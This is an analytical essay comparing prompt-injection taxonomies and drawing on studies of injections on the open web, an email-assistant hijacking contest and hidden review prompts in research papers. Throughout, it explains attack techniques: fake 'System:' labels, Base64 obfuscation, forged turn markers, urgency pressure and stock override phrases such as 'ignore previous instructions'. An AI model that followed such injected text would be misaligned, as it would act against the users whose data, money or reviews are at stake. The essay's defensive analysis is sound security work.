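Tactics based on goals help an analyst trace an intrusion. Someone who breaks into a company's network usually has to get in, gain further privileges, avoid detection and carry data out. An analyst who finds data leaving the network knows from the list of tactics to look for the way in and any privileges gained along the way. Lu accepts that this structure works well for traditional cyber operations.

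It can also work for prompt injection, as an attack by HiddenLayer's own researchers shows. In February 2026 they demonstrated a web page that could take over OpenClaw, an AI agent. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the page imitated the agent's internal control markers, forged a message from the user, and got the agent to run a script that planted lasting instructions. MITRE added the attack to ATLAS as a case of command and control. Somebody cleaning up after it would need to know the sequence of steps, because blocking the page would not remove the planted instructions.

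Lu objects to goal-based tactics because the same observable prompt behaviour can serve many objectives. The forged user message in the OpenClaw attack could instead have asked for a password file or an offensive poem. If a scheme files forged messages under a goal, the analyst has to guess the goal before using the scheme. Lu makes the same point about "ignore previous instructions", which means little until the analyst knows what the attacker wanted the system to do afterwards.

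The strength of this objection depends on the evidence. If a log shows an agent mailing a confidential thread to an outside address, an analyst can fairly call this "exfiltration" without taking a view on why the attacker wanted the thread. MITRE's tactics are the goals of individual steps, and a step can have an obvious goal even when the whole attack does not. The objection is much stronger when the analyst has only the text, or when the injection failed before the system did anything.

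The two vocabularies can also be used together. Parker and colleagues say their taxonomy can sit beneath the prompt injection entries in ATLAS and OWASP's list and doesn't compete with either. An analyst could then describe the OpenClaw attack as command and control in MITRE's terms and add the spoofing techniques from HiddenLayer's taxonomy.

### How HiddenLayer rebuilt its objectives

HiddenLayer kept objectives in a separate layer, but its list of them was inconsistent at first. The 2025 version was an unstructured list of nine entries: leaks of the model's context, leaks of other data, jailbreaks (also called alignment bypass), task hijacking, misuse of tools or agents, toxic output, hallucination, filter evasion, and a joint entry for denial of service and resource exhaustion.

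Lu later wrote that some of these described intent, some impact, some a class of failure and some a method. For example, task redirection is something an attacker might want, while hallucination is a failure that can happen without any attacker. Filter evasion is a method, and alignment bypass is often only a condition that lets the attacker do something else, such as steal data or trigger a tool.

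The mixture would have made it hard to count attacks by objective. Suppose an attacker encodes a request to get it past a filter, and the request makes an agent use its mail tool to send out customer records. Filter evasion, tool exploitation and data leakage all apply. One analyst might count the attack three times, while another might count it once, under whichever entry seemed most important.

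In the June 2026 version, Lu put 22 objectives under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Filter evasion and alignment bypass are no longer objectives, and Lu split the joint entry for denial of service and resource exhaustion into four objectives. One objective, violating a content policy, is subdivided by kind of content, such as phishing or extremist material. These subtypes describe the content the attacker tried to elicit, and whether that content broke the rules depends on each system's policy.

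The new structure is limited because it places each objective under only one of three headings, which Lu calls impacts and insists are not objectives. Unauthorised tool use comes under integrity, although its main consequence in the supplier case would be a loss of confidentiality. Not every exposed system prompt contains confidential information, either. An analyst would do better to use the three headings to find objectives, then work out the impact separately, based on what the system could reach.

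### PIAtlas, a scheme for construction alone

Damianakis and Psounis classify only construction in their taxonomy, PIAtlas. They leave out objectives, which avoids the problem of inferring them. They also leave out delivery and what they call the search method, which is how the attacker found or generated the text, for example by hand or with a program that tries many variants.

One scheme starts from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction, which is not meant to describe the model's architecture. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against the instructions it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation, and chooses a form for its response. Each of these six decisions depends on a different part of the text. An attacker can change any one part while leaving the request and the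 other five parts unchanged, so the scheme has one class for each part.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Why it can work | Applied to the supplier's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training teaches models to follow instructions, and they separate instructions from data poorly | A bare order to forward the thread, or the same order after a command to ignore earlier ones |
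| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Models learn to trust the format of a conversation, including its labels | "System:" in front of the order |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read the text | Many filters look for plain English, while the model can also read codes and other languages | The order in Base64 or in French |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Models are trained to be helpful and pick up human responses to pressure from human writing | A claim that auditors need the thread by five o'clock |
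| Scenario framing | The role or situation | A model's willingness to comply depends on the setting it is given | A claim that the assistant is in a simulation and no mail will really leave |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A model that has started to comply tends to continue | A ban on asking the employee to confirm |

The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. They apply to stretches of text, so one injection can belong to several classes. If the supplier's message had a fake system label and an invented deadline, it would count as structural spoofing because of the label, social engineering because of the deadline, and instruction manipulation because it gives an order.

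Each class has a test that an annotator can apply to the text without guessing what the attacker wanted. The annotator first decodes anything hidden, since the other tests require readable text, and then checks for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering. The annotator checks for instruction manipulation last. Even a plain order passes that test, so an injection that fits no other class still gets one.

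In hard cases, the category usually depends on which part of the text the words change. A claim to be the administrator is social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing if it appears in a fake system tag. An attacker who claims a role is using social engineering, while one who gives the model a role is using scenario framing. Marking an order as important changes only the instruction, whereas citing a real-world deadline gives the model a reason to obey it. Arguing that the model should not refuse is social engineering, but forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

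A similar rule separates obfuscation from delivery. Altering the characters that reach the model is obfuscation, while hiding text from people in the browser but passing it to the model unchanged is delivery. This rule helps explain why Base64 appears on both sides of Unit 42's division. In one example, a script decoded the instructions in the browser and added them to the page as invisible text, so an AI system reading the finished page would find ordinary words. In another, the instructions stayed encoded in the page's markup, so the model had to decode them.

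Damianakis and Psounis don't claim that their list of six classes is final. They accept that social engineering and scenario framing could sensibly be merged, though this would lose the difference between a reason and a situation. They would add a seventh class only for a mechanism that no existing class covers or could absorb, that occurs in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and that has a distinct kind of defence against it.

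The boundary between construction and objective is not always clear either. One benchmark includes injections that make a model answer in a cipher or with deliberate misspellings. The construction is output coercion, because the text forces a particular form of response, but getting that response is also the attacker's whole objective. Damianakis and Psounis mark these cases as partly outside their scheme.

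Leaving out delivery is a bigger problem. PIAtlas describes the EchoLeak email as instruction manipulation, because the email addressed a human reader and presented its orders as routine steps, and as social engineering, because it gave "compliance" as the reason for not mentioning the email. Neither label covers the automatic image loading or the Teams service that carried the data out. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that in many disclosed incidents the trick that mattered was the delivery, which includes how the text or the answer is displayed.

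### A comparison of 44 schemes

Damianakis and Psounis checked whether earlier schemes had already covered construction. They collected the taxonomies, standards and label sets for prompt injections and jailbreaks that they could find from 2022 to September 2026, and tried to place each category from 44 of them in PIAtlas. Of the 1,488 categories, 779 fitted at least one of PIAtlas's six classes and the other 709 (48 per cent) fitted none.

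Those 709 include objectives, but also delivery channels, search methods, stages of an attack, levels of trust, the component under attack, the reasons safety training fails, and the attacker's access to the model. Some of the 779 are also mixed, such as NIST's "disruptive output formatting". The split therefore shows how often categories for wording share a scheme with quite different kinds of category, not how evenly researchers divide their attention between aims and methods. Two analysts who pick different labels from such a scheme may be answering different questions.

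No category required a seventh class, and Damianakis and Psounis treat this as evidence, though not proof, for their six. The test was fairly easy to pass because they sorted the categories themselves, a category could fit more than one class, and instruction manipulation is broad enough to include any plain command. They also treated categories on another axis as outside the scheme, so no such category could count against it.

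Only eight of the 29 schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main table have a category for structural spoofing. ATLAS has one, for false entries in a searchable store, but NIST and OWASP have none. An analyst using only NIST's categories could record who controlled the supplier's message but could not classify a fake "System:" label inside it.

### The supplier's message under four schemes

The table shows how four schemes classify three messages. The original is a bare order to forward the thread. The second version adds the fake label. The third is worded like the original but asks the assistant to pay an invoice, which assumes the assistant has a payment tool.

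| Scheme | Original message | With "System:" added | With a request for payment instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; exfiltration through an agent's tool | No change | Indirect prompt injection; use of an agent's tool, without exfiltration |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Privacy compromise, by an attacker who controls a resource | No change | Integrity violation, by an attacker who controls a resource |
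| HiddenLayer's APE | Possibly no technique; inferred objective, taking a user's data | Adds a spoofing technique under context manipulation; same inferred objective | Possibly no technique; inferred objective, unauthorised tool use |
| PIAtlas | Instruction manipulation | Adds structural spoofing | No change |

The fake label does not change the attack's category under ATLAS or NIST, and the new request does not change it under PIAtlas. A team using only PIAtlas would put the theft and the fraudulent payment in the same category, although they would affect the company very differently. If the team used only NIST's categories, it would miss a change in wording that might determine whether a filter caught the message.

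HiddenLayer's scheme records both changes, each in its own layer. But its objectives are still inferences, based in this table only on the request. If the original message was only a researcher's test, the objective entry, taking a user's data, would be wrong, but the technique entry would still be correct.

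## Does the method reveal the objective?

HiddenLayer's scheme sets no fixed link between technique and objective. A large set of real injections could settle whether the two are related in practice, if each text had one label for its wording and another for its author's apparent objective. If wording predicts the objective, some techniques should appear mainly with certain objectives.

### Injections on the open web

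Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by searching about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

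The search produced 31,206 candidates, about half of which were false alarms, such as tutorials that quote an injection. The researchers checked every candidate, partly in groups and partly one by one, and kept 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. In Common Crawl, about eight pages in a million contained an injection. Site operators had planted 78 per cent of the injections, and most of the rest were in content that other people had posted on a platform, such as job adverts.

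When the researchers ignored small differences, such as the topic of a requested story, the 15,387 injections fell into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95 per cent of cases. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, is a command for an AI system to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues labelled objectives and techniques separately. They grouped texts with similar meanings, and two researchers gave each group one or more objective labels. A language model judged whether each template fitted the description of a technique, such as an attempt to override earlier instructions, and the researchers reviewed the results.

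The researchers identified six objectives. System disruption mostly means making an AI system produce useless output. Data protection means telling the system not to reuse or train on a page's content, and AI bot identification means trying to make it reveal that it is an AI. Reputation manipulation is the promotion of a product, person or source, and data exfiltration is an attempt to obtain secrets or a system prompt. The researchers used the sixth label, "generic content override", when a text plainly replaced the system's task but they could not tell why.

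The table counts objective labels for five of the eight techniques. Task override means ordering the model to drop earlier instructions. Jailbreak framing means telling the model that its restrictions no longer apply, authority pressure means using rank or urgency, and output constraint means dictating the answer's format, language or style. Conditional targeting means using phrases such as "if you are an AI".

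| Objective | All labels | Task override | Jailbreak framing | Authority pressure | Output constraint | Conditional targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System disruption | 8,894 | 8,885 | 4,080 | 524 | 1,235 | 739 |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 4,081 | 2,499 | 428 | 1,142 | 987 |
| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 3,031 | 1,139 | 593 | 49 | 189 |
| Generic content override | 2,632 | 2,632 | 1,609 | 1,684 | 1,469 | 471 |
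| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 1,520 | 315 | 298 | 1 | 40 |
| Data exfiltration | 13 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20,249 | 20,160 | 9,646 | 3,527 | 3,899 | 2,427 |

### What an override tells an analyst

A task override, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, is the best-known sign of a prompt injection, but it barely helps an analyst estimate whether the objective is system disruption. System disruption accounts for 8,894 of the 20,249 objective labels in the collection (43.9 per cent) and 8,885 of the 20,160 labels on injections with a task override (44.1 per cent).

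This had to happen, because nearly every injection in the collection contains an override. For any objective O and method M,

P(O | M) / P(O) = P(M | O) / P(M) ≤ 1 / P(M).

The left-hand side is the factor by which seeing the method multiplies the objective's share. It is at most 1 / P(M), which it reaches when every injection with that objective uses the method. Overrides appear in 15,309 of the 15,387 injections, or 99.5 per cent, so finding one can multiply any objective's share by at most about 1.005.

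Hidden text is also weak evidence of any particular objective, such as fraud or theft, because about 87 per cent of these injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. More than half of the hidden ones were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. An objective's share of the hidden injections can therefore be at most about 1.14 times its share of all the injections.

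The absence of an override reveals more about the objective. Only 89 labels belong to injections without one, and 65 of those are AI bot identification, a category that makes up 15 per cent of all labels. A site that wants to catch automated job applications can ask an AI system to include a certain phrase in its answer, without cancelling any of the system's other instructions.

There may be many more injections like this on the web. Khodayari and colleagues relied heavily on override phrases to find candidates, and they acknowledge that their search may miss implicit, disguised and non-English injections. Nearly all the injections they found include an override partly because of how they searched.

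### Techniques that shift the estimate

Authority pressure makes a much bigger difference. Generic overrides make up 13 per cent of all labels, but about 48 per cent (1,684 of 3,527) of the labels on injections that use authority pressure. This is the largest increase in the table, but it does little to help an analyst identify the objective, because the generic override label means that the researchers could not work out the purpose.

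The result is more useful when generic overrides are excluded. Among the remaining labels, the share for reputation manipulation rises from 9 to 16 per cent when authority pressure is present, and the share for AI bot identification rises from 18 to 32 per cent, while system disruption falls from 50 to 28 per cent. An analyst who finds authority pressure should therefore rank the possible objectives differently, but no single objective accounts for even a third of the labels in these cases.

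An output constraint almost rules out reputation manipulation as the objective. Reputation manipulation accounts for 7.5 per cent of all labels but only one of the 3,899 labels on injections with an output constraint. This is partly because the definition of an output constraint covers restrictions on format, language and style, but not content. An instruction such as "write only positive things" restricts content, so none of the 502 injections that demand positive reviews counts as having an output constraint.

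These figures are shares of labels, and an injection can have more than one objective label. An analyst may prefer the share of injections with a given objective, alone or with others. Khodayari and colleagues also report how many injections use each technique, so an analyst can calculate both shares.

| Technique found | Objective | Share of labels, before and after | Share of injections, before and after |
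|---|---|---|---|
| Task override | System disruption | 43.9% → 44.1% | 57.8% → 58.0% |
| Jailbreak framing | System disruption | 43.9% → 42.3% | 57.8% → 61.0% |
| Authority pressure | Generic content override | 13.0% → 47.7% | 17.1% → 58.8% |
| Output constraint | Generic content override | 13.0% → 37.7% | 17.1% → 54.2% |
| Output constraint | Reputation manipulation | 7.5% → 0.03% | 9.9% → 0.04% |
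| Conditional targeting | Data protection | 20.2% → 40.7% | 26.6% → 80.4% |

Jailbreak framing is not much evidence for or against system disruption, which is slightly less likely with it by one count and slightly more likely by the other. Conditional targeting, the use of a phrase such as "if you are an AI", is the best clue in the table. Data protection is an objective of 27 per cent of all injections but 80 per cent of those with such a phrase. This is plausible because an author who wants to forbid AI systems to use a page has to address them somehow.

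Khodayari and colleagues class 598 injections as honeypots, a kind of AI bot identification meant to make a system reveal itself as a bot. One tells the system to request a particular web page and supply its model name and the answer to a sum. All but two of the honeypots use jailbreak framing, but that framing does not show that an injection is a honeypot, because only 9 per cent of the 6,694 injections that use it are honeypots.

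### Copies, overlaps and circular labels

The collection's 15,387 injections include far fewer independent examples, because many are copies of one another. The ten templates found on the most pages account for 11,306 injections, or 73 per cent. One website contains 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to another site. Almost all of the 542 demands to be cited as a source seem to come from one template on one host.

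The findings on techniques also rest on few templates. The 80 per cent figure for conditional targeting is based on 53, and the near-absence of reputation manipulation among output constraints is based on 35. One large website could create or remove an association like these by changing a line of text.

The objective labels overlap partly because the list mixes what authors want with why they want it. There are 20,249 of these labels, almost a third more than there are injections. In one example, the author tells AI systems to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up all their intellectual property. Returning random numbers is a form of disruption, while protecting the site's content is a reason for wanting that disruption and so is closer to a motive. The list includes both "system disruption" and "data protection" as objectives.

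The most serious limitation is that the researchers inferred the objectives largely from the texts, and none of the injections' authors confirmed them. The table therefore measures how well wording predicts a careful reader's opinion of the author's purpose. If the reader took "if you are an AI" as a sign of a protective author, the labelling itself created some of the link between conditional targeting and data protection. Labelling techniques separately from objectives reduces this problem but can't remove it, because both labels depend on the same words.

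### One objective, many methods

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which the organisers set the objective and 839 people chose their own methods to try to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each contestant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past any defences, and make the assistant call its mail tool with the right recipient and text.

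On three of the four levels, the assistant had to send the word "confirmation" to a set address. On the fourth, it had to send a profit forecast contained in another email. The contestants made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct.

The teams used very different methods to get that one word sent. Some of the top teams inserted the special markers that separate turns of a conversation, so that the model would treat their text as a new request from the user. Another successful entry was a chatty note from "Nate", who says the boss is yelling and offers pizza and beer for sending the confirmation.

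Damianakis and Psounis labelled a random sample of 4,000 templates from the first phase of the contest, using the six construction classes of PIAtlas. They did the same for 4,663 templates from thirteen published benchmarks.

| Construction class | Contest | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 76% | 35% |
| Obfuscation | 69% | 5% |
| Social engineering | 67% | 29% |
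| Output coercion | 12% | 8% |
| Scenario framing | 4% | 14% |

If the objective determined the method, each class would appear in nearly all the contest templates or hardly any. Instruction manipulation fits this pattern, but it covers any plain order, so it can't distinguish one attack from another. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering each appear in many templates but are missing from many others. The average contest template belongs to about 3.3 classes, compared with 1.9 for the benchmarks.

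Obfuscation is about thirteen times as common in the contest as in the benchmarks, probably because the contestants faced working defences, knew which ones, and learned after each attempt how far it had got. Benchmark designers usually write a fixed set of attacks in advance. The difference between the columns could mislead an analyst into thinking that people obfuscate when they want an assistant to send an email.

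Abdelnabi and colleagues found other signs that the target shapes the method. Direct instructions worked on Phi-3, one of the two models in the contest, while GPT-4o-mini needed text that seemed to fit the user's task. For the second phase, the organisers blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, and removed special markers, so contestants had to find new wording even though the assistant still had to send the same email. The successful attacks from that phase alone fell into twelve families, including forged summaries, social pressure and imitations of the tool's own format.

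The contest also provides evidence that attackers can use one method for several objectives. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted attacks from the contest to other tasks by either paraphrasing the attacks or changing the agent. The attacks succeeded 37 per cent of the time against a simplified coding agent and 28 to 45 per cent of the time on file-management tasks.

Method and objective may still be related. Damianakis and Psounis pooled all four levels, so their percentages could hide a difference between contestants who had to send a fixed word and those who had to steal a figure. The third and fourth levels would allow a fair comparison, because the assistant retrieves emails the same way on both and only the topic and the attacker's task change. The contestants also differ from most attackers, because they were competing for prizes and a place on a leaderboard, and the email was worth nothing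 to them.

People who plant injections in web pages have little chance to improve their wording, since few of them can see how an AI system responds. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models that received the page as plain text. The web collection has six objectives and very repetitive wording, while the contest had two tasks and hundreds of thousands of different texts. Defences and feedback seem to affect an attacker's choice of method more than the objective does.

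### Unit 42's separate counts

Unit 42 also labels intent and method separately, but publishes only the totals for each, without the number of injections behind them.

| Rank | Intent | Delivery | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant output, 28.6% | Visible plaintext, 37.8% | Social engineering, 85.2% |
| 2 | Data destruction, 14.2% | Text hidden in HTML attributes, 19.8% | JSON or syntax injection, 7.0% |
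| 3 | Bypassing AI content moderation, 9.5% | Text hidden by page styling, 16.9% | Instructions in several languages, 2.1% |

The injections have a wide range of intents, but 85.2 per cent of them use social engineering. These totals don't show which wording goes with which intent, but they limit how strong the link could be. If the shares describe the same set of injections, finding social engineering could raise the estimated chance that an injection aims at irrelevant output from 28.6 per cent to at most 33.6 per cent (28.6 / 85.2). That maximum assumes that every injection with this aim uses social engineering. For data destruction, the estimate could rise from 14.2 to at most 16.7 per cent.

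Unit 42's twelve published examples suggest that an attack's method reveals little about its objective, though Unit 42 chose them as illustrations, not as a random sample. All twelve have the social engineering label, yet they cover ten intents. Delivery varies more, but the four examples that try to make an agent spend money each deliver their text differently: through a script that runs when the page loads, in an HTML attribute, positioned off the screen, and hidden by page styling. Two attempts to destroy data and an order to print "cabbage" five million times also hide their text with page styling.

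Khodayari and colleagues also include the "cabbage" text among their examples. They classify it as system disruption, and its opening words are a textbook task override. Unit 42 classifies it as minor resource exhaustion by social engineering. Much of the difference between 99 per cent override and 85 per cent social engineering may therefore come from the labels rather than the attacks.

### How much weight a method can bear

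A method is evidence for an objective only if attackers with that objective use it more often than other attackers do. Suppose an analyst reads the supplier's message, with its order to forward the thread, and thinks theft is twice as likely as a harmless test. The analyst then notices a fake "System:" label. If thieves use such labels three times as often as testers, the odds of theft rise from two to one to six to one, but if both use them equally often, the odds don't change.

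None of these three collections provides that ratio for private email. Everyone in the contest was in effect a tester, and the other two collections come from the public web, where theft is probably rarer than in email. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to exfiltrate data among 15,387 injections.

On present evidence, an analyst should give an override no weight in deciding between objectives, but should treat phrases such as "if you are an AI" as a reason to look for a protective author. Most other techniques fall somewhere in between, and the published figures depend too heavily on a few copied texts to place them exactly. The request is usually a better guide than the technique. If two injections begin with the same order to ignore all previous instructions, but one then asks for random numbers and the other for a perfect score for a job candidate, their authors probably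 want different things.

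## What goes wrong when each method is assigned one motive?

An analyst who assigns one motive to each method will classify every override phrase as an attack, every hidden instruction as cheating, and every prompt that wastes tokens as sabotage. Each of these rules fails on real examples, and the resulting errors affect which texts trigger alerts, how a security team responds, and what it concludes from its statistics.

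### Phrases that attack nothing

People who write about prompt injection have to quote it, so phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" appear in many harmless texts. In 2026 Google searched Common Crawl, the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues also used, for such phrases. Most matches in a simple search were harmless, and many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles.

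Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about half of their candidate matches as injections, but the rate varied widely by source. In Common Crawl, 12,075 of 27,860 matches were injections (43 per cent), compared with 3,312 of 3,346 (99 per cent) from Censys and Shodan. Part of the difference probably comes from HTTP headers, where they accepted every match as an injection because such phrases have no use in standard web traffic.

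The phrases look even less reliable when counted by website. They appeared on 999 hosts in Common Crawl, of which only 285 had a confirmed injection. A company that blocked every site with a match would needlessly block the other 714, including some that its security staff read to learn about the attacks.

False matches can also make attacks appear to be increasing. If a hundred writers quote the same injection after an attack is disclosed, a count of matching phrases rises by at least a hundred, even though none of those quotations is an attack.

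A web page can quote attacks and also contain an instruction that its author wants AI systems to follow. Unit 42's article on web injections describes a dozen attacks and begins by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational, ignore the commands below, leave the text in the images unread and stay away from the listed links. If a user asks an agent to read the text in those images and the agent refuses because of this directive, text on a web page has overridden the user. That is how a prompt injection works, but nobody would call Unit 42 the attacker. A rule that treats every instruction to AI readers as hostile would flag a warning meant to protect them.

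### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, journalists found hidden prompts in 17 research papers whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025). The papers were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The prompts, in white or microscopic text, told AI tools to review the papers favourably. These instructions could only affect reviewers who gave the paper to a language model.

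In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers. Ten contained an order to give a positive review, three contained an order to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to call groundbreaking and weaknesses to call minor and easy to fix.

The people responsible gave opposed accounts of their motive, even though the request seems to leave little doubt about it. A professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn, according to The Decoder. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports a conversation with an author who had begun hiding prompts for that reason. One of the author's three reviewers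 had recommended rejection, although the other two leaned towards acceptance. That reviewer ignored follow-up questions, and the editors did not find a replacement. An author in that position might want to expose the reviewer, retaliate, and get the paper accepted.

Lin doubts that these prompts were traps. A real trap would make a neutral or obviously wrong request, such as asking for a review of a different paper, while an order for praise benefits the author whether or not it exposes anyone. Such an order would also make a poor trap, because honest reviewers write positive reviews too. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test in which a model gave a paper a very high rating even without the hidden prompt. With the prompt, the model still included negatives despite the order to leave them out.

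Conference organisers have since used the same method for the opposite purpose, to detect reviewers' use of language models. *Publication Ethics*, a July 2025 statement by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), had already called this acceptable, while treating a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if its author intended to obtain a favourable review. ICML had forbidden reviewers to use language models, but it did not accept this as an excuse for authors. It compared the hidden prompt to a bribe, which is misconduct to offer even when the reviewer is forbidden to take it. The organisers found a handful of hidden prompts in accepted papers and reported the authors to ICML's board, but they didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

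The organisers of the 2026 conference hid prompts themselves. They added an invisible instruction to the PDF of every submission, telling any language model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

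ICML acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The phrases exposed language model use in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 of these reviewers. Of the 506, 398 had been designated to review on behalf of papers they had submitted, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2 per cent of submissions.

ICML's rules for the same conference listed prompt injection, alongside collusion, as an abuse of peer review that could lead to rejection, yet the organisers used it themselves for enforcement. If 497 papers were about 2 per cent of submissions, ICML received roughly 25,000. A scanner that labelled every hidden instruction as cheating would have flagged the reviewers' copies of all of them. Compared with the 18 papers that Lin found a year earlier, this would look like a huge rise in misconduct.

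Reviewers can make the same mistake. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid prompts in papers in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist, noticed one in the first paper he reviewed, assumed its authors had put it there, and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading an online discussion. Some of the phrases, such as "This work addresses the central challenge", could pass for praise that an author had planted. The committee has told reviewers who ask about the prompts not to penalise individual papers, but Auer suspects reviewers who never asked may have rejected other papers.

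Injections in recruitment also serve two purposes. Khodayari and colleagues found some that promote job candidates to AI screening systems, and others in application forms meant to catch candidates who apply through an AI agent. A label such as "hiring injection" would group the two together.

Lin calls hidden, self-serving prompts a "questionable research practice", a term that describes what the authors did without deciding why they did it. It allows for motives that range from thoughtless copying to calculated manipulation. An editor can act on it without proving intent, whereas ICML's 2025 rule requires that proof.

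### Conflicting labels for wasted tokens

Prompts that waste an AI system's resources have received several incompatible labels. Unit 42 treats instructions to repeat a word as minor. Google describes an injection that tries to send AI readers to a second page, which streams text forever. Google classifies this as "deterring AI agents", although it calls the technique insidious and thinks the page's author may hope to waste resources or cause timeouts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which summarizes Google's findings, lists the same class among malicious injections.

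| Text | Who classified it | Label | Judgement about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to print "cabbage" five million times | Unit 42 | Minor resource exhaustion, low severity | Playful, protective or otherwise not malicious |
| Orders to repeat nonsense or produce excessive text, as a class | Khodayari and colleagues | System disruption | Offensive |
| A lure to a page that never finishes loading | Google | Deterring AI agents | Wants to keep AI systems away |
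| Injections that deter AI agents, as a class | Help Net Security | Denial of service | Malicious |

In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey explains what he wanted the "cabbage" prompt to do. He describes feeling numb when he learned that OpenAI had copied his writing without his permission. He expected AI companies to ignore or get around the usual ways of blocking their scrapers, so he proposed ending every post on his site with a hidden order that would make a model do something slow and expensive, and ideally crash it. His page gives the number of repetitions as 100,000, while an annotated version on another site, Bailey and Bell's *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, quotes the five million that Unit 42 found.

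Bailey's objective was therefore to impose costs and perhaps deny service, and his motives were protection and protest. Khodayari and colleagues call prompts of this kind "offensive", which describes what he hoped would happen to the model but not why he wanted it. "Protective" is right about the motive, but "playful" hardly fits someone who compares himself to the Luddites and feels guilty about the environmental impact. The low severity rating is still reasonable, because Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* reports that the hidden order had no effect when ChatGPT and Perplexity were asked to summarise one of Bailey's posts.

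Unit 42's scheme can also assign different severities to much the same result. "Benign anti-scraping" is low severity, while "AI access restriction", which means making an AI assistant refuse to process a page, is medium. A hidden notice that stops an assistant from summarising an article could fit either category, so the alert the security team receives may depend on the analyst's opinion of the author.

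Defenders can respond wrongly even if the severity rating is correct. Unit 42 lists one of Bailey's articles, about accessibility settings, among its indicators of compromise, which are signs of an attack that defenders often load into blocking tools. The same list includes the fake betting site, under a heading that describes the pages only as containing injections. That description is accurate, but a blocking tool would treat Bailey's blog and the fake betting site alike.

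These labels have a large effect on statistics. Khodayari and colleagues divide objectives into offensive, defensive and underspecified. Of their 20,249 objective labels, 10,428 (51 per cent) are offensive, and 8,469 of those are for garbage injection, a subcategory that covers instructions to return random text, repeat nonsense or produce enough output to exhaust the context window. If the researchers had counted garbage injection as defensive, the offensive share would have been about 10 per cent.

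The case for moving at least some of them is strong. Site operators planted 78.4 per cent of the injections in the collection, leaving only about 3,320 from other people. Even if all of those were among the 8,469 garbage injections, at least 5,145 (61 per cent) would still be in the site operators' content. An operator who tells visiting AI systems to return random numbers is probably trying to make the site useless to scrapers. But operators aren't always defending themselves, as the fake betting site shows, so labelling every operator's injections "defensive" would also be a guess.

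A growth rate can also change meaning when someone regroups the categories behind it. Google reported a 32 per cent rise in its "malicious" category between November 2025 and February 2026, and it uses that word in the names of only two classes, exfiltration and destruction. Help Net Security quotes the figure after a longer list of malicious injections that includes search manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents, so its readers could easily conclude that all of these had grown by that much. Google also says that most of the injections it found, including destructive ones, seemed to come from individuals running experiments or pranks, so even the original category may include injections by people who meant no harm.

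### A step mistaken for the goal

Unit 42 gives system prompt leaks its highest severity rating, partly because attackers can use them to plan jailbreaks. The label "system prompt leakage" describes only the first step of such an attack. A team that assumes the leak was the attacker's goal might rewrite the prompt and close the case instead of watching for a jailbreak that uses what the attacker learned.

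The same mistake can affect a count of data thefts. Of the 13 attempts at data exfiltration in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, nine targeted a system prompt and four targeted secrets. If the nine were preparation for something else, or only curiosity, more than two-thirds of the category is weak evidence of how many people on the open web are trying to steal data for its own sake.

A harmless request can also be the first step of a serious attack. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint's researchers found a widely distributed injection that appeared to be a test, possibly to find out which AI systems were vulnerable before a more damaging attack. Google's category of harmless pranks includes prompts that make an assistant change its tone. If whoever wrote the prompt can see the output, the change in tone also shows them that the assistant follows injected instructions. Classifying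 every silly request as a prank would mean overlooking these possible tests.

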